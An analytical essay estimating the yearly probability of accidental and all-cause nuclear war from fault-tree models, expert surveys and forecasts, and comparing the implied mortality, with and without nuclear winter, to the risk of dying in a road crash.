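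## How likely is an accidental nuclear war in a given year?

No country is known to have launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, a fault or an unauthorised order. That record is about eighty years long, which sounds reassuring, but it fits very different levels of risk. If the chance of an accidental war is p every year, and one year does not affect the next, then

chance of T years without a war = (1 − p)^T

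| Yearly chance of accidental war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war practically rule out a 10 percent chance per year, but they do little to distinguish 0.01 percent from 1 percent, a hundredfold difference. Someone who thought those two equally likely eighty years ago should now give the lower one a 69 percent probability. Statisticians often set the upper limit at the annual chance that would have given such a record only a 5 percent probability, which here is 3.7 percent, but the record sets no lower limit.

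Researchers break the path to war into steps. Some of the early steps have happened often enough to count, and researchers have to estimate how likely the rest are.

### False alarms between the United States and Russia

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how small failures combine into a large one, to model how the United States or Russia could launch nuclear weapons after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. This is only part of the risk of accidental nuclear war, because it leaves out unauthorised launches, weapons that detonate because of a fault, and every other nuclear-armed country.

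The model assumes that both countries follow the American warning procedure. When one type of sensor reports a possible missile, officers hold a Missile Display Conference to check it. Between 1977 and 1983 they held 43 to 255 of these a year. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the report, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. There were two of these in each of three years and none in the other four. If the officers are still highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, and the president has to decide whether to launch. As far as anyone knows, the United States has never held one. The president would have up to half an hour to decide if the missiles came from Russian soil, and practically no time if they came from a submarine near the coast.

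The model multiplies along each path and adds up the paths:

yearly rate = sum over all kinds of false alarm of (alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches)

No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues needed a rule for something that has had n opportunities to happen and never has. They began by treating every chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updated on the n cases in which nothing happened. The average of the result is

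average chance = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

They knew of one false alarm that had made a leader consider an immediate nuclear response, in Russia in 1995. With that one case, the rule gives an average chance of one in three that the next such alarm ends in a launch, compared with one in two if there had been no cases. Both numbers depend mostly on the starting assumption and hardly at all on evidence about presidents.

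Barrett and colleagues used the same rule for the chance that a serious alarm reaches the leader, so having fewer alarms can leave the estimated yearly chance almost unchanged. If a country had two serious alarms a year for the 37 years the paper covers, and none of the 74 reached the leader, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 76 for each alarm and 2 ÷ 76, or 2.6 percent, for each year. With only one alarm a year, the result is 1 ÷ 39, which is also 2.6 percent. In Barrett and colleagues' own tests, cutting the number of false alarms reduced the risk proportionally less. For calm periods, then, the model's answer depends largely on the number of years in which nothing happened, as in the table above.

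The model treats crises separately. It gives a crisis on the scale of Cuba in 1962 a yearly chance of between 0 and 6 percent, most likely 2, and a length of 13 to 30 days. Multiplying the averages gives about 14 hours of crisis a year. Those hours contribute about half the total risk, because in a crisis both countries would act on weaker evidence. An alarm from a single sensor might be enough for them to act if officers could not explain it in time.

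The model's mean estimate is 2 percent a year and its median 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. The mean is higher than the median because a few combinations of inputs give high probabilities of war. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected mortality, although people quote the median more often.

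As a check, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war put an upper limit of 8 percent on the yearly probability. The period without one has since grown to about 51 years, which lowers the limit to 5.7 percent, so the top of their range now looks too high. They thought their rule probably overestimated the probability of some steps, but that the model might still underestimate the total because it leaves out many possible failures. The alarm data are now more than forty years old, and NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, has not published any since the mid-1980s.

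An older calculation gives a far lower figure. In 1985 Marsh, who had compiled the false-alarm data, calculated how often a radar and a satellite would both give a false alarm within 27 minutes, the flight time of a land-based missile. Baum reports the result in his 2018 review as about once in 20,000 years, or 0.005 percent a year. That is about 400 times lower than Barrett's mean, and it would be lower still if it included the chance that the alarms lead to a launch. But the figure holds only if the two systems fail independently. A real rocket that looks like a missile could mislead both at once, and so could a training tape loaded at the wrong time, which has happened.

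### Crises like Cuba

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, based his estimate on crises instead of alarms. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he counted three events in fifty years that could have set off a crisis over Cuba: the American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6 percent a year. One of the three led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of that step at 33 percent. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.2 to 1 percent chance per year that a crisis over Cuba leads to nuclear use.

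Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, describes a fourth step, from the first use of a nuclear weapon to full-scale war. Baum's review gives a range of 0.02 to 0.5 percent with this step included. This range and the one without the fourth step are both cited as Hellman's estimate and are easy to confuse.

Both figures cover only one route to war, a crisis like that of 1962, in which a government might use nuclear weapons deliberately, by escalation or by mistake, so neither is an estimate for accidents alone. Hellman calls the range a lower bound because it leaves out all other routes. That would be right if the inputs were known, but they aren't. Baum objects that the first two inputs should have had ranges as well, and the second rests on a single crisis.

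By 2021 Hellman had simplified the method and widened it to cover a major nuclear war from any cause. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he argues that 10 percent a year is too high because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He considers 0.1 percent too low because it implies that the world could probably continue relying on deterrence for a thousand years, surviving about fifteen crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis if one occurred every 66 years. He settles on 1 percent, between the two, with a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

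The argument against 10 percent is sound, since the chance of 66 years without nuclear war would be about one in a thousand. The argument against 0.1 percent depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put them at up to one in a hundred. If Kennedy was right, one such crisis every 66 years means a yearly chance of 0.5 to 0.8 percent from such crises alone. If Bundy was right, the yearly chance is at most 0.015 percent, and the world would have an 86 percent chance of getting through all fifteen crises. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks the history could support either estimate.

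Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the risk before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk since then to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1.2 percent a year to 17 percent. Even at 17 percent a year, there would be a 48 percent chance of going four years without a nuclear war, so the absence of one since 2022 is only weak evidence against his estimate. But 17 percent is far above any other estimate considered here.

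### What near misses show

Hellman defends the use of near misses with the example of the Concorde. Its tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash in July 2000 began this way. Nobody had died in a Concorde crash before then, so by that measure it had been the safest airliner in the world, but studying the tyre failures would have revealed more about the danger than counting crashes.

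*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that led, or might have led, to nuclear war, including the Second World War. It sorts them under 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin, whether by accident or on purpose.

Baum and colleagues gave no probability for any of the scenarios or for the total. They thought any figure would involve a lot of guesswork and probably be badly wrong. To estimate one, they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. A 2014 study argued that many came quite close, while one from 2017 argued that none since 1945 had.

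One dispute concerns a Soviet submarine that American ships forced to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis. In some accounts, its captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov only helped calm the captain, and the submarine never came close to firing. Hellman thinks it is reasonable to put the chance that the torpedo would have been used at around 25 percent, but someone who believes the second version would put it near zero.

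In the Future of Life Institute's *What Are the Odds of Nuclear War?* (2018), Robert de Neufville calls the list a convenience sample of whatever has become public. It includes no incidents from China's nuclear programme, which probably reflects secrecy at least as much as safety. He adds that people have exaggerated some of the incidents in retelling them.

One of the best-known false alarms can be read either as a sign of danger or as evidence that the safeguards work. On September 26, 1983, a tense time a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov suspected a false alarm and refused to report them, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours recounts in *Nuclear weapons*. The incident is alarming because so much depended on one man's judgement. But if Petrov had passed the warning on, his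 superiors and then the Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it, and there were no missiles for radar to confirm. In their fault tree, Barrett and colleagues count the incident as a serious alarm that did not reach the Soviet leaders.

On January 25, 1995, a Norwegian rocket built to study the northern lights looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had passed the message to the operators. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who supposedly activated the case used to authorise a nuclear strike, then decided against one. De Neufville cautions that nobody really knows how close he came.

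The rocket case is the more worrying of the two, even though relations between Russia and the United States were much better in 1995. The advance notice should have prevented the alarm but didn't, and one leader then had only minutes to decide how to respond. The case also suggests that a false alarm can reach a leader outside a crisis. However, Baum cites both cases as evidence that people hold back when they suspect an alarm is false, even before they can confirm it.

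Both readings are partly right, because a near miss is evidence about two steps at once. It shows that the early steps happen, which raises the estimate, and it adds a case in which the last step did not, which lowers it. Barrett's rule can combine the two. Suppose k false alarms have reached a leader in fifty years and none has led to a launch. The alarms come at a rate of k ÷ 50 a year, and the chance that any one of them leads to a launch is 1 ÷ (k + 2), so

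yearly chance of launch = k ÷ (50 × (k + 2))

One such alarm gives an estimate of 0.7 percent a year, two give 1 percent, and ten give 1.7 percent. If the archives revealed a second case like that of 1995, the estimate should rise by half rather than double. However many cases turned up, it could never pass 2 percent, because a leader would have held back in every one. The calculation treats all alarms as equally convincing, though some were surely more convincing than others.

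In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), Luisa Rodriguez points out that many of the false alarms ended in much the same way, with officers finding no other sign of an attack and tracing the fault. In 1960 a warning system reported Soviet missiles with 99.9 percent certainty, and the cause turned out to be the rising moon. This is some evidence that checking one system against another works, though Rodriguez considers the evidence very weak. The check is less useful when a real rocket sets off the alarm. It would also be weaker in a crisis, when officers following American procedure would accept a signal from one type of sensor and might treat even a broken sensor as a sign of attack.

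### What experts and forecasters say

Surveys avoid having to model each step, but none of them gives a separate figure for accidental war. The yearly figures in the table, except Barrett's and Hellman's, are converted from forecasts over longer periods. Most of the survey figures come from 80,000 Hours' collection. Good Judgment Inc. uses "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, and Metaculus is a public forecasting site. The Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists.

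| Estimate | Yearly chance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | Mean 2%, median 0.9% | False alarms only, US and Russia |
| Hellman, 2021 | About 1% | All causes, major war |
| Lugar survey of security experts, 2005 | 2.2% | All causes, including terrorism |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, 2008 | 0.39% | All causes, at least 1 million killed |
| PS21 survey of security experts, 2015 | 0.24% | All causes, US and Russia |
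| Good Judgment Inc., 2018 | 0.40% | All causes, state attack with at least one death |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | 0.54% | All causes, more than 1,000 killed |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022: specialists | 0.61% | All causes, more than 1,000 killed |
| Metaculus, 2024 | 0.92% | All causes, any detonation as an act of war |
| Metaculus, 2024 | 0.28% | All causes, nuclear exchange |

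Much of the spread in the estimates comes from asking about different events. Metaculus forecasters consider a single detonation more than three times as likely as a nuclear exchange. In the 2008 survey, the estimated chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a billion people was 0.12 percent a year, less than a third of the chance of one that kills a million.

Rodriguez combined several of these sources to estimate a yearly chance of 1.1 percent for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. Both figures cover war from any cause, and Rodriguez warns that they look more precise than they are. They match simple averages of the numbers in the article. For any nuclear war, those numbers are 2.2 percent from the Lugar survey, 0.39 percent from the 2008 survey, 0.40 percent from Good Judgment Inc., and 1.4 percent from the historical record of one nuclear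 war in 74 years.

Two of those four don't fit the question well. The war of 1945 was a deliberate attack on a country without nuclear weapons, so it is a poor guide to wars between nuclear-armed states. And 79 percent of the Lugar respondents expected any nuclear attack to be carried out by terrorists. As a crude correction, keeping only the other 21 percent of the Lugar estimate reduces it from 2.2 to about 0.5 percent. Dropping the historical figure and using the corrected Lugar figure lowers the average for any war from 1.1 to about 0.4 percent, close to the other surveys' estimates.

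The figure for the United States and Russia, 0.38 percent, has a different problem. It matches the average of three estimates: a median of 0.9 percent from Barrett's model, 0.24 percent from the PS21 survey and 0.01 percent from Good Judgment Inc. The model contributes nearly four fifths of the total but covers only false alarms, while the two surveys cover every cause. Using the model's mean instead of its median would raise the average to 0.75 percent.

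The three numbers also contradict one another. False alarms are only one cause of war, so they can't be more likely to start a war between the two countries than all causes together. Either Barrett's median is nearly four times too high, if not more, or the experts' 0.24 percent is too low. The model's range is wide enough to allow the first possibility. The forecasters at Good Judgment Inc. considered only the period up to the start of 2021, so their tiny figure is little guide to later years.

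Most of the survey estimates put the chance of nuclear war from any cause between about 0.3 and 1 percent a year. 80,000 Hours gives a wider range of 0.25 to 2.5 percent, but its author suspects that anything above 1 percent is a little too high for an average year. For accidental war alone, the model's wide range is nearly the only estimate available. The survey estimates include accidental war, so if they are right, the chance of accidental war alone is lower, probably a few tenths of a percent a year or less.

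### David Gross's 35 years

In April 2026 the physicist David Gross, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2004, put the chance of nuclear war from any cause at 2 percent a year. He told Live Science that because of this danger "you have about 35 years". Ghose, in *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, quotes him calling the 2 percent figure "not a rigorous estimate". Gross doubled older estimates of 1 percent because arms control treaties have lapsed, there are now nine nuclear powers, and some of them are at war.

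The chance of at least one war in T years is whatever remains after subtracting the chance of none:

chance of at least one war in T years = 1 − (1 − p)^T

With p at 2 percent and T at 50 years, this gives 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. That leaves a 36 percent chance of no nuclear war, which is hardly "very small". The 35 years that Gross cites is the half-way point, by which the chance of war has just passed 50 percent. The average wait is longer, because some wars would come very late:

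average wait = 1 ÷ p = 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years

In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*, Gross calls 35 years the "mean lifetime" of today's children. He also gives 67 years for a yearly chance of 1 percent. At that rate, the chance that war has happened reaches one half after 69 years, but the average wait is 100 years. Confusing the two makes war sound nearer than his own estimate implies.

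His assumption that a nuclear war would kill everyone makes a bigger difference. In Xia's famine estimates, the smallest war leaves about 4 percent of humanity without food and the largest about 80 percent. A person's chance of dying in a nuclear war within fifty years is therefore well below the 64 percent chance that one happens.

The formula also works only if the yearly chance stays the same. In *Reflections*, Scouras objects to compounding the risk over many years, because the world changes too fast to assume that the danger will not decline. It could also grow, as Gross thinks it has. Even if the yearly chance is constant, not knowing its size changes the result. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 0 or 4 percent a year. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of war within fifty years is half of 87 percent, or about 44 percent, instead of the 64 percent that a known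 2 percent a year would give. The chance for a single year is 2 percent either way, so yearly figures are safer to work with.

### Is any number worth having?

Scouras doubts all of these estimates. In the Lugar survey, 79 experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Only 18 of them chose the most popular bracket, 1 to 9 percent. The true chance can lie in only one bracket, so most of the experts must have been wrong. He also noticed that personal estimates tend to be 1 percent or 50 percent, which suggests that people use these numbers to mean "unlikely" or "who knows" and have no finer sense of the odds.

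More analysis has not brought the estimates closer together either. Scouras compares two calculations of the chance that terrorists will set off a nuclear bomb. One gave 29 percent over ten years and the other gave less than one in a million per attempt. The units differ, but the estimates would still be far apart even if terrorists made thousands of attempts.

Baum replies that governments cannot avoid weighing the risks, whether or not they write the numbers down. Keeping missiles on high alert, ready to launch within minutes, may deter a deliberate attack, but it also makes an accidental launch easier. Knowing that both risks exist is not enough for a government to choose, because the safer choice depends on how much each risk changes. In an invented example, high alert lowers the yearly chance of deliberate war from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. The world is then slightly safer if high alert raises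 the yearly chance of accidental war from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, but more dangerous if the increase is to 0.3 percent.

This is a good argument for trying to estimate the risk, but it does not improve the existing estimates. Baum and his colleagues accepted this when they built a model and left the numbers out. Baum told the Future of Life Institute that he still did not know whether accidental or intentional war was the greater worry, and the choice of alert level depends on the answer.

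Scouras thinks even a very wide range of estimates is useful, because it undermines the common belief that the risk is surely low. Models can also help compare policies when their estimates of the total risk are doubtful. In Barrett's model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. Even if the real risk were ten times smaller than the model's estimate, the move could still cut it by about two thirds. A comparison with road deaths depends on the total risk, so if the yearly chance of war is wrong by a factor of ten, the expected number of deaths is too.

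## Is nuclear war likelier to kill you than a road crash?

Baum made his Vienna claim in a talk called "What is the risk of nuclear war?", which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Speaking Engagements* page lists under December 8 and 9, 2014. The claim covers nuclear war from any cause, and Baum gave no figures in the newsletter that reported it. He added that the longer the world waits, the more likely a war becomes. But a person's chance of dying in a crash also adds up over the years, so this doesn't affect the comparison.

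Five years earlier, the physicist Max Tegmark (2009) estimated in *Accidental Nuclear War* that the chance of an accidental war between two superpowers in his lifetime was about 30 percent, which he thought was about the same as his chance of getting cancer. If he expected to live another forty years, the chance of war was 0.9 percent a year. Neither estimate is a chance of dying, since many people survive cancer and many might survive the war.

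Tegmark later gave a much higher figure for a single crisis. During the war in Ukraine, he multiplied three guesses, of 30, 80 and 70 percent, and got about 17 percent (*Why I think there's a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear war*). We can learn little from that about the risk in an average year, which is what we need to compare with road deaths.

### The road figure

The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year. In a world of 8 billion people,

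1.19 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000149, or about 149 micromorts a year

The American figure is somewhat lower. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier 2016) puts an American's yearly chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395, or 106 micromorts. In 2023, when about 41,000 people died on American roads, the chance was about 122 micromorts.

These figures include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who account for over half of the world's road deaths. Counting only people inside cars would lower the road figure a good deal and set a lower bar for Baum's claim, so the calculations below use all road deaths.

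### How likely would war have to be?

Setting the expected mortality of nuclear war equal to the road rate gives the chance at which the two dangers are the same size:

break-even chance per year = road death rate ÷ share of people the war kills

| Share of humanity killed | Break-even chance per year | A war or death toll of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.7% | 100 small weapons in South Asia, explosions only |
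| 1% | 1.5% | Slightly more deaths than in the Second World War |
| 4% | 0.37% | The same 100 weapons, with famine after 5 Tg of soot |
| 5% | 0.30% | 4,400 explosions over cities, without famine |
| 10% | 0.15% | 800 million deaths |
| 25% | 0.06% | Famine after about 31 Tg of soot |
| 60% | 0.025% | Between Xia's 47 and 150 Tg cases |
| 80% | 0.019% | Famine after 150 Tg of soot |

If the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 0.015 percent, a road crash is likelier to kill you, even if the war would kill everyone. If the chance is 2 percent a year, the two risks are equal when a war would kill 0.75 percent of humanity, or 60 million people.

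Two percent is the mean estimate in the false-alarm model that Baum had published with Barrett and Hostetler the year before Vienna. He had also given a talk on inadvertent war between the United States and Russia at a United Nations meeting that spring. So he may well have had a calculation like this in mind. If so, he didn't need to count deaths from nuclear winter, because a large exchange between those two countries could kill 60 million people with blast and fire alone.

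But in Baum's later review, the version of the model that assumes leaders never believe an alarm in calm times puts the chance of a false alarm starting a nuclear war anywhere from 0.001 to 5 percent a year. At the low end, false alarms are a negligible danger compared with traffic.

### What the published estimates imply

The next table applies the same two death tolls to several estimates of the chance of a major war, nearly all for one between the United States and Russia. It assumes the war kills 5 percent of humanity without nuclear winter and 25 percent with it. The 5 percent is close to Xia's figure for 4,400 explosions, so it's high for a smaller war. The 25 percent is roughly what Xia's famine figures give for Rodriguez's central estimate of 31 Tg.

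The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for cost-effective causes for donors, studied sudden global cooling in *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*. The paper uses a yearly chance of 0.1 percent for a war that involves the United States or Russia and has at least 100 nuclear detonations.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Micromorts without nuclear winter | Micromorts with nuclear winter |
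|---|---|---|---|
| **Accidents alone** | | | |
| Marsh, two false alarms at once | 0.005% | 3 | 13 |
| Barrett and colleagues, low end | 0.02% | 10 | 50 |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | 0.9% | 450 | 2,250 |
| Barrett and colleagues, mean | 2% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| **All causes** | | | |
| CEARCH | 0.1% | 50 | 250 |
| PS21 survey of security experts | 0.24% | 120 | 600 |
| Rethink Priorities | 0.38% | 190 | 950 |
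| Hellman | 1% | 500 | 2,500 |
| **Road deaths** | | **149** | **149** |

Published estimates for accidental nuclear war vary so widely that they support almost any answer. The four estimates for nuclear war from any cause are closer together, but for two of them the answer depends on whether nuclear winter is included. Including it raises CEARCH's estimate from a third of the road death rate to about 1.7 times that rate, and the security experts' estimate from slightly below the road death rate to about 4 times it.

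How confident would someone have to be in nuclear winter for the claim to hold? At 0.24 percent a year, a war has to kill 6.2 percent of humanity on average to match road deaths. The explosions supply 5 points of that. Nuclear winter adds 20 points whenever it happens, so it would have to follow only about 6 percent of such wars. At 0.1 percent a year, the war has to kill about 15 percent on average, and nuclear winter would have to follow about half of them. (If the explosions killed only 2 percent of people, these figures would rise to 18 and 57 percent.)

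A person who accepts the security experts' figure can therefore agree with Baum even if they are quite sceptical that burning cities would cause nuclear winter. With CEARCH's figure, they would have to think nuclear winter at least as likely as not to agree with Baum.

The table leaves out forecasts for nuclear war of any size, such as the superforecasters' 0.54 percent, because most of the wars they cover might be far too small to cause a famine.

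The 2008 survey of experts on catastrophic risk avoids this problem because its questions covered death tolls. Respondents put the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a billion people at 0.12 percent a year. A billion people are an eighth of humanity today, so those wars alone would amount to at least 150 micromorts a year, almost exactly the road rate. Smaller wars, and wars that kill more than a billion, would push the total above that. This is only one survey, but it supports Baum's claim and tests it more directly than most of the others do.

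### An estimate one tenth as high

Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for ALLFED, adjusted CEARCH's analysis in an online comment and got a very different answer. Grilo put expected mortality from nuclear winter at 7.32 micromorts a year. Adding direct deaths brought the total for nuclear war to about 14, less than a tenth of the road rate. Grilo's earlier *More global warming might be good to mitigate the food shocks* (2023) took the unusual position that a warmer world would suffer less from a sudden loss of sunlight.

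Most of the inputs come from Stan Pinsent, who built CEARCH's model. Pinsent (2024), in *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, works through these steps:

- A war with at least 100 detonations that involves the United States or Russia has a chance of about 10 percent a century.
- On average, about 30 percent of the weapons hit cities. The rest add hardly any soot to the stratosphere.
- A hundred small weapons over cities would put between 0.0044 and 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, with a probability of 90 percent.
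- About 80 percent of these large wars would therefore cool the land by less than 1 degree.
- If the land cools by between 1 and 2.65 degrees, there is an 80 percent chance that nobody starves, an 18 percent chance that 3 percent of humanity does, and a 2 percent chance that 6 percent does.

The result is an average of 75,000 deaths a year from nuclear winter, or about 9 micromorts. Pinsent contrasts this with a 1 percent yearly risk of a nuclear winter that kills billions, which would average tens of millions of deaths a year.

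The estimate depends mostly on the soot range. The top of the range is the 5 Tg from Toon's group. The bottom is 0.2 Tg, Pinsent's reading of the Los Alamos work, divided by 45 to allow for soot that never reaches the stratosphere. The midpoint on Pinsent's logarithmic scale is only about 0.15 Tg.

Grilo thought the famine step still overestimated deaths from mild cooling, and tested it against the eruption of Tambora in 1815. Farmland then cooled by about 1 degree, and there was little international trade in food. Grilo calculated that, at CEARCH's death rates, 27 million people would have starved, or 2.6 percent of humanity. Europe recorded about 65,000 famine deaths. Grilo attributed half of these to the eruption, multiplied by 14 to allow for unrecorded deaths from poor nutrition, and got 0.2 percent of Europeans. People are also far richer today. Grilo therefore cut the death rate for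 a cooling of 1.5 degrees to a fifth of Pinsent's figure, made smaller cuts for stronger cooling, and left the rates for 8 degrees or more unchanged.

Pinsent welcomed the test but did not change the model. Nobody was counting deaths worldwide in 1815, so a famine that killed 1 percent of humanity might have gone unnoticed, especially if most of the victims lived in Asia or Africa. More importantly, few people then depended on imported food. Today, if governments panicked and banned exports, people could starve even in countries whose own harvests were barely affected. Xia calculated that a halt in trade would leave about 350 million people without food even in a year of normal weather, which supports Pinsent's point. Tambora is therefore good evidence of how a degree of cooling affects farms, but much weaker evidence of how it would affect people who now rely on imported grain.

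### ALLFED's objections

ALLFED objected to CEARCH's inputs at nearly every step. It considered CEARCH's estimate of the chance of war too low and cited published estimates as high as 1 percent a year, mainly because of the risk of inadvertent war. Grilo replied that those estimates concern any launch of a nuclear weapon, which need not lead to a hundred detonations. His correction is fair for some of the estimates, but a country that launched on a false alarm of a massive attack would be very unlikely to fire only one missile.

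ALLFED also expects an inadvertent war to do more damage than a planned one. A government that believes enemy missiles are already on their way has little reason to fire at silos that are already empty, so it may aim at infrastructure instead. Once a war has begun, each side is also under pressure to use its land-based missiles and bombers before it loses them. This would make a war of thousands of detonations more likely than CEARCH had assumed.

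Pinsent reran the model to see how much these points mattered. In the original version, a quarter of the wars cooled the land by more than 0.66 degrees. Counting only wars with more than 1,000 detonations raised that figure to 1.24 degrees. It rose to 3 degrees when Pinsent kept the original wars but assumed between 10 and 100 percent of the soot that Toon's group predicts. The amount of soot per burning city therefore matters much more than the number of weapons.

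Mike Hinge of ALLFED argued that Pinsent's soot estimate wrongly blended two separate outcomes. Either cities burn in firestorms and much of the smoke rises high, or they don't and very little does. Hinge would estimate how often firestorms form and weight the soot accordingly. He also distrusted the Los Alamos result because its model had not reproduced anything like the cloud over Hiroshima. Pinsent agreed that the crux was whether firestorms form, but he could find no fair way to weight the two possibilities and called the range he had used "inevitably highly subjective".

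Hinge has the stronger argument, given the simulations that include heat from condensation. They make the low end of Pinsent's range hard to defend for dense cities in humid air, though it may still be right for spread-out suburbs. Pinsent's range also assumes that Toon's figure is almost certainly too high, because it gives a 90 percent chance that the amount of soot is between a thousandth of that figure and the full figure.

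### Two gaps in the low estimate

Grilo's total of 14 micromorts has a problem that ALLFED's objections don't cover. To add the direct deaths, Grilo assumed that famine from the cold kills 1.16 times as many people as the weapons do. This ratio came from Grilo's earlier model, in which a large war killed 4.4 percent of humanity through cold and about 3.8 percent directly. In the CEARCH-based calculation, the cold kills only about 0.7 percent. Keeping the ratio lowers direct deaths to about 0.6 percent, or 50 million people, even though less soot would not make the explosions less deadly.

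CEARCH counts wars with at least 100 detonations, while Grilo's earlier model counted only those with at least about 1,070, so the right figure for direct deaths is probably between 0.6 and 3.8 percent. That gives a total of 14 to 45 micromorts. Even the top of this range is less than a third of the road rate, so the correction weakens Grilo's conclusion but does not overturn it.

The other gap is that Pinsent's estimate covers only a war between the United States and Russia, while Baum's claim covers every nuclear war. Pinsent's 0.1 percent is about a third of the Metaculus forecast for any war with at least 100 detonations. He defended the lower figure by saying that most of the experts he had asked saw India and Pakistan as one of the main threats of such a war. That is a good reason to leave them out of an estimate for the United States and Russia, but a comparison with road deaths should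 include them.

If the nuclear wars missing from the estimate have a combined chance of 0.2 percent a year, and each resembles the exchange of 100 small weapons, their explosions alone add 8 micromorts a year. Deaths from the famine that Xia et al. project after 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) of soot bring the total added to about 80.

Grilo's earlier model also gives a much higher risk than the comment. It put the chance of a large war at 3.3 percent before 2050, or about 0.13 percent a year, and gave equal weight to the soot estimates of Toon's group and of Los Alamos. Including the model's direct deaths, the total is about 104 micromorts, or 70 percent of the road rate. It is about 55 with Los Alamos's soot estimate alone and about 510, more than three times the road rate, with Toon's alone. The yearly chance of war is nearly the same as CEARCH's, and the difference between 14 and 510 micromorts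 comes almost entirely from how many people each war is estimated to kill.

### Why the mean and the median can disagree

Each calculation so far has used a single figure for the chance of war. Someone unsure of that figure can use the same beliefs to get opposite answers about whether nuclear war or a road crash is likelier to kill them.

Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent, and a war would kill a tenth of humanity. The median chance is 0.1 percent, which gives 100 micromorts, less than the road rate. The mean is

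(0.01 + 0.1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.37 percent

which gives 370 micromorts, two and a half times the road rate.

If there were 30,000 worlds, with 10,000 at each level of risk, a single year would bring one war among the safest worlds, ten among the middle ones and a hundred among the most dangerous. That is 111 wars in 30,000 worlds, a mean risk of 0.37 percent. A person who doesn't know which kind of world this is should therefore use the mean to work out the chance of dying in a nuclear war this year.

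Two thirds of those worlds have a risk below the road rate. So nuclear war can be likelier to kill you, given what we know, even though the real risk is probably smaller than that of driving. Barrett's model shows the same thing with published numbers. If a war would kill 1 percent of humanity, the model's mean of 2 percent a year gives 200 micromorts, which is above the road rate, and its median of 0.9 percent gives 90, which is below it.

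The mean depends heavily on the highest guess. In the example, the 1 percent case supplies nine tenths of the total. If that case is given a probability of only 10 percent and the other two split the rest equally, the mean falls to 0.15 percent, and expected mortality is almost exactly the road rate. In this example, then, nuclear war is likelier to kill you than a road crash only if the 1 percent case deserves a weight of more than about one in ten, and no one has the data to settle that.

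The result also depends on how different forecasters' estimates are combined. A comment on CEARCH's *Intermediate report on abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* recommends taking the geometric mean of their odds instead of averaging their probabilities. If one expert says 10 percent and another says 0.1 percent, their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds and taking the square root gives about 1 to 95, or 1 percent, while the simple average is 5 percent. If the second expert lowers the estimate tenfold, to 0.01 percent, the combined odds fall to about 1 to 300, but the simple average hardly changes.

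This method reduced CEARCH's then-current probability of nuclear winter to 18 percent of its original value. A cut of that size would reduce the security experts' figure from 600 micromorts, four times the road rate, to 107, which is below the road rate.

The right method depends on what the numbers represent. If two people made different guesses from much the same evidence, combining their odds is reasonable. But if the numbers come from rival accounts of the world, such as "leaders always dismiss false alarms" and "leaders sometimes believe them", and each account has a known probability, the weighted average is correct. Estimates of nuclear war are a mixture of both, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison that comes out close.

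### The answer for one person

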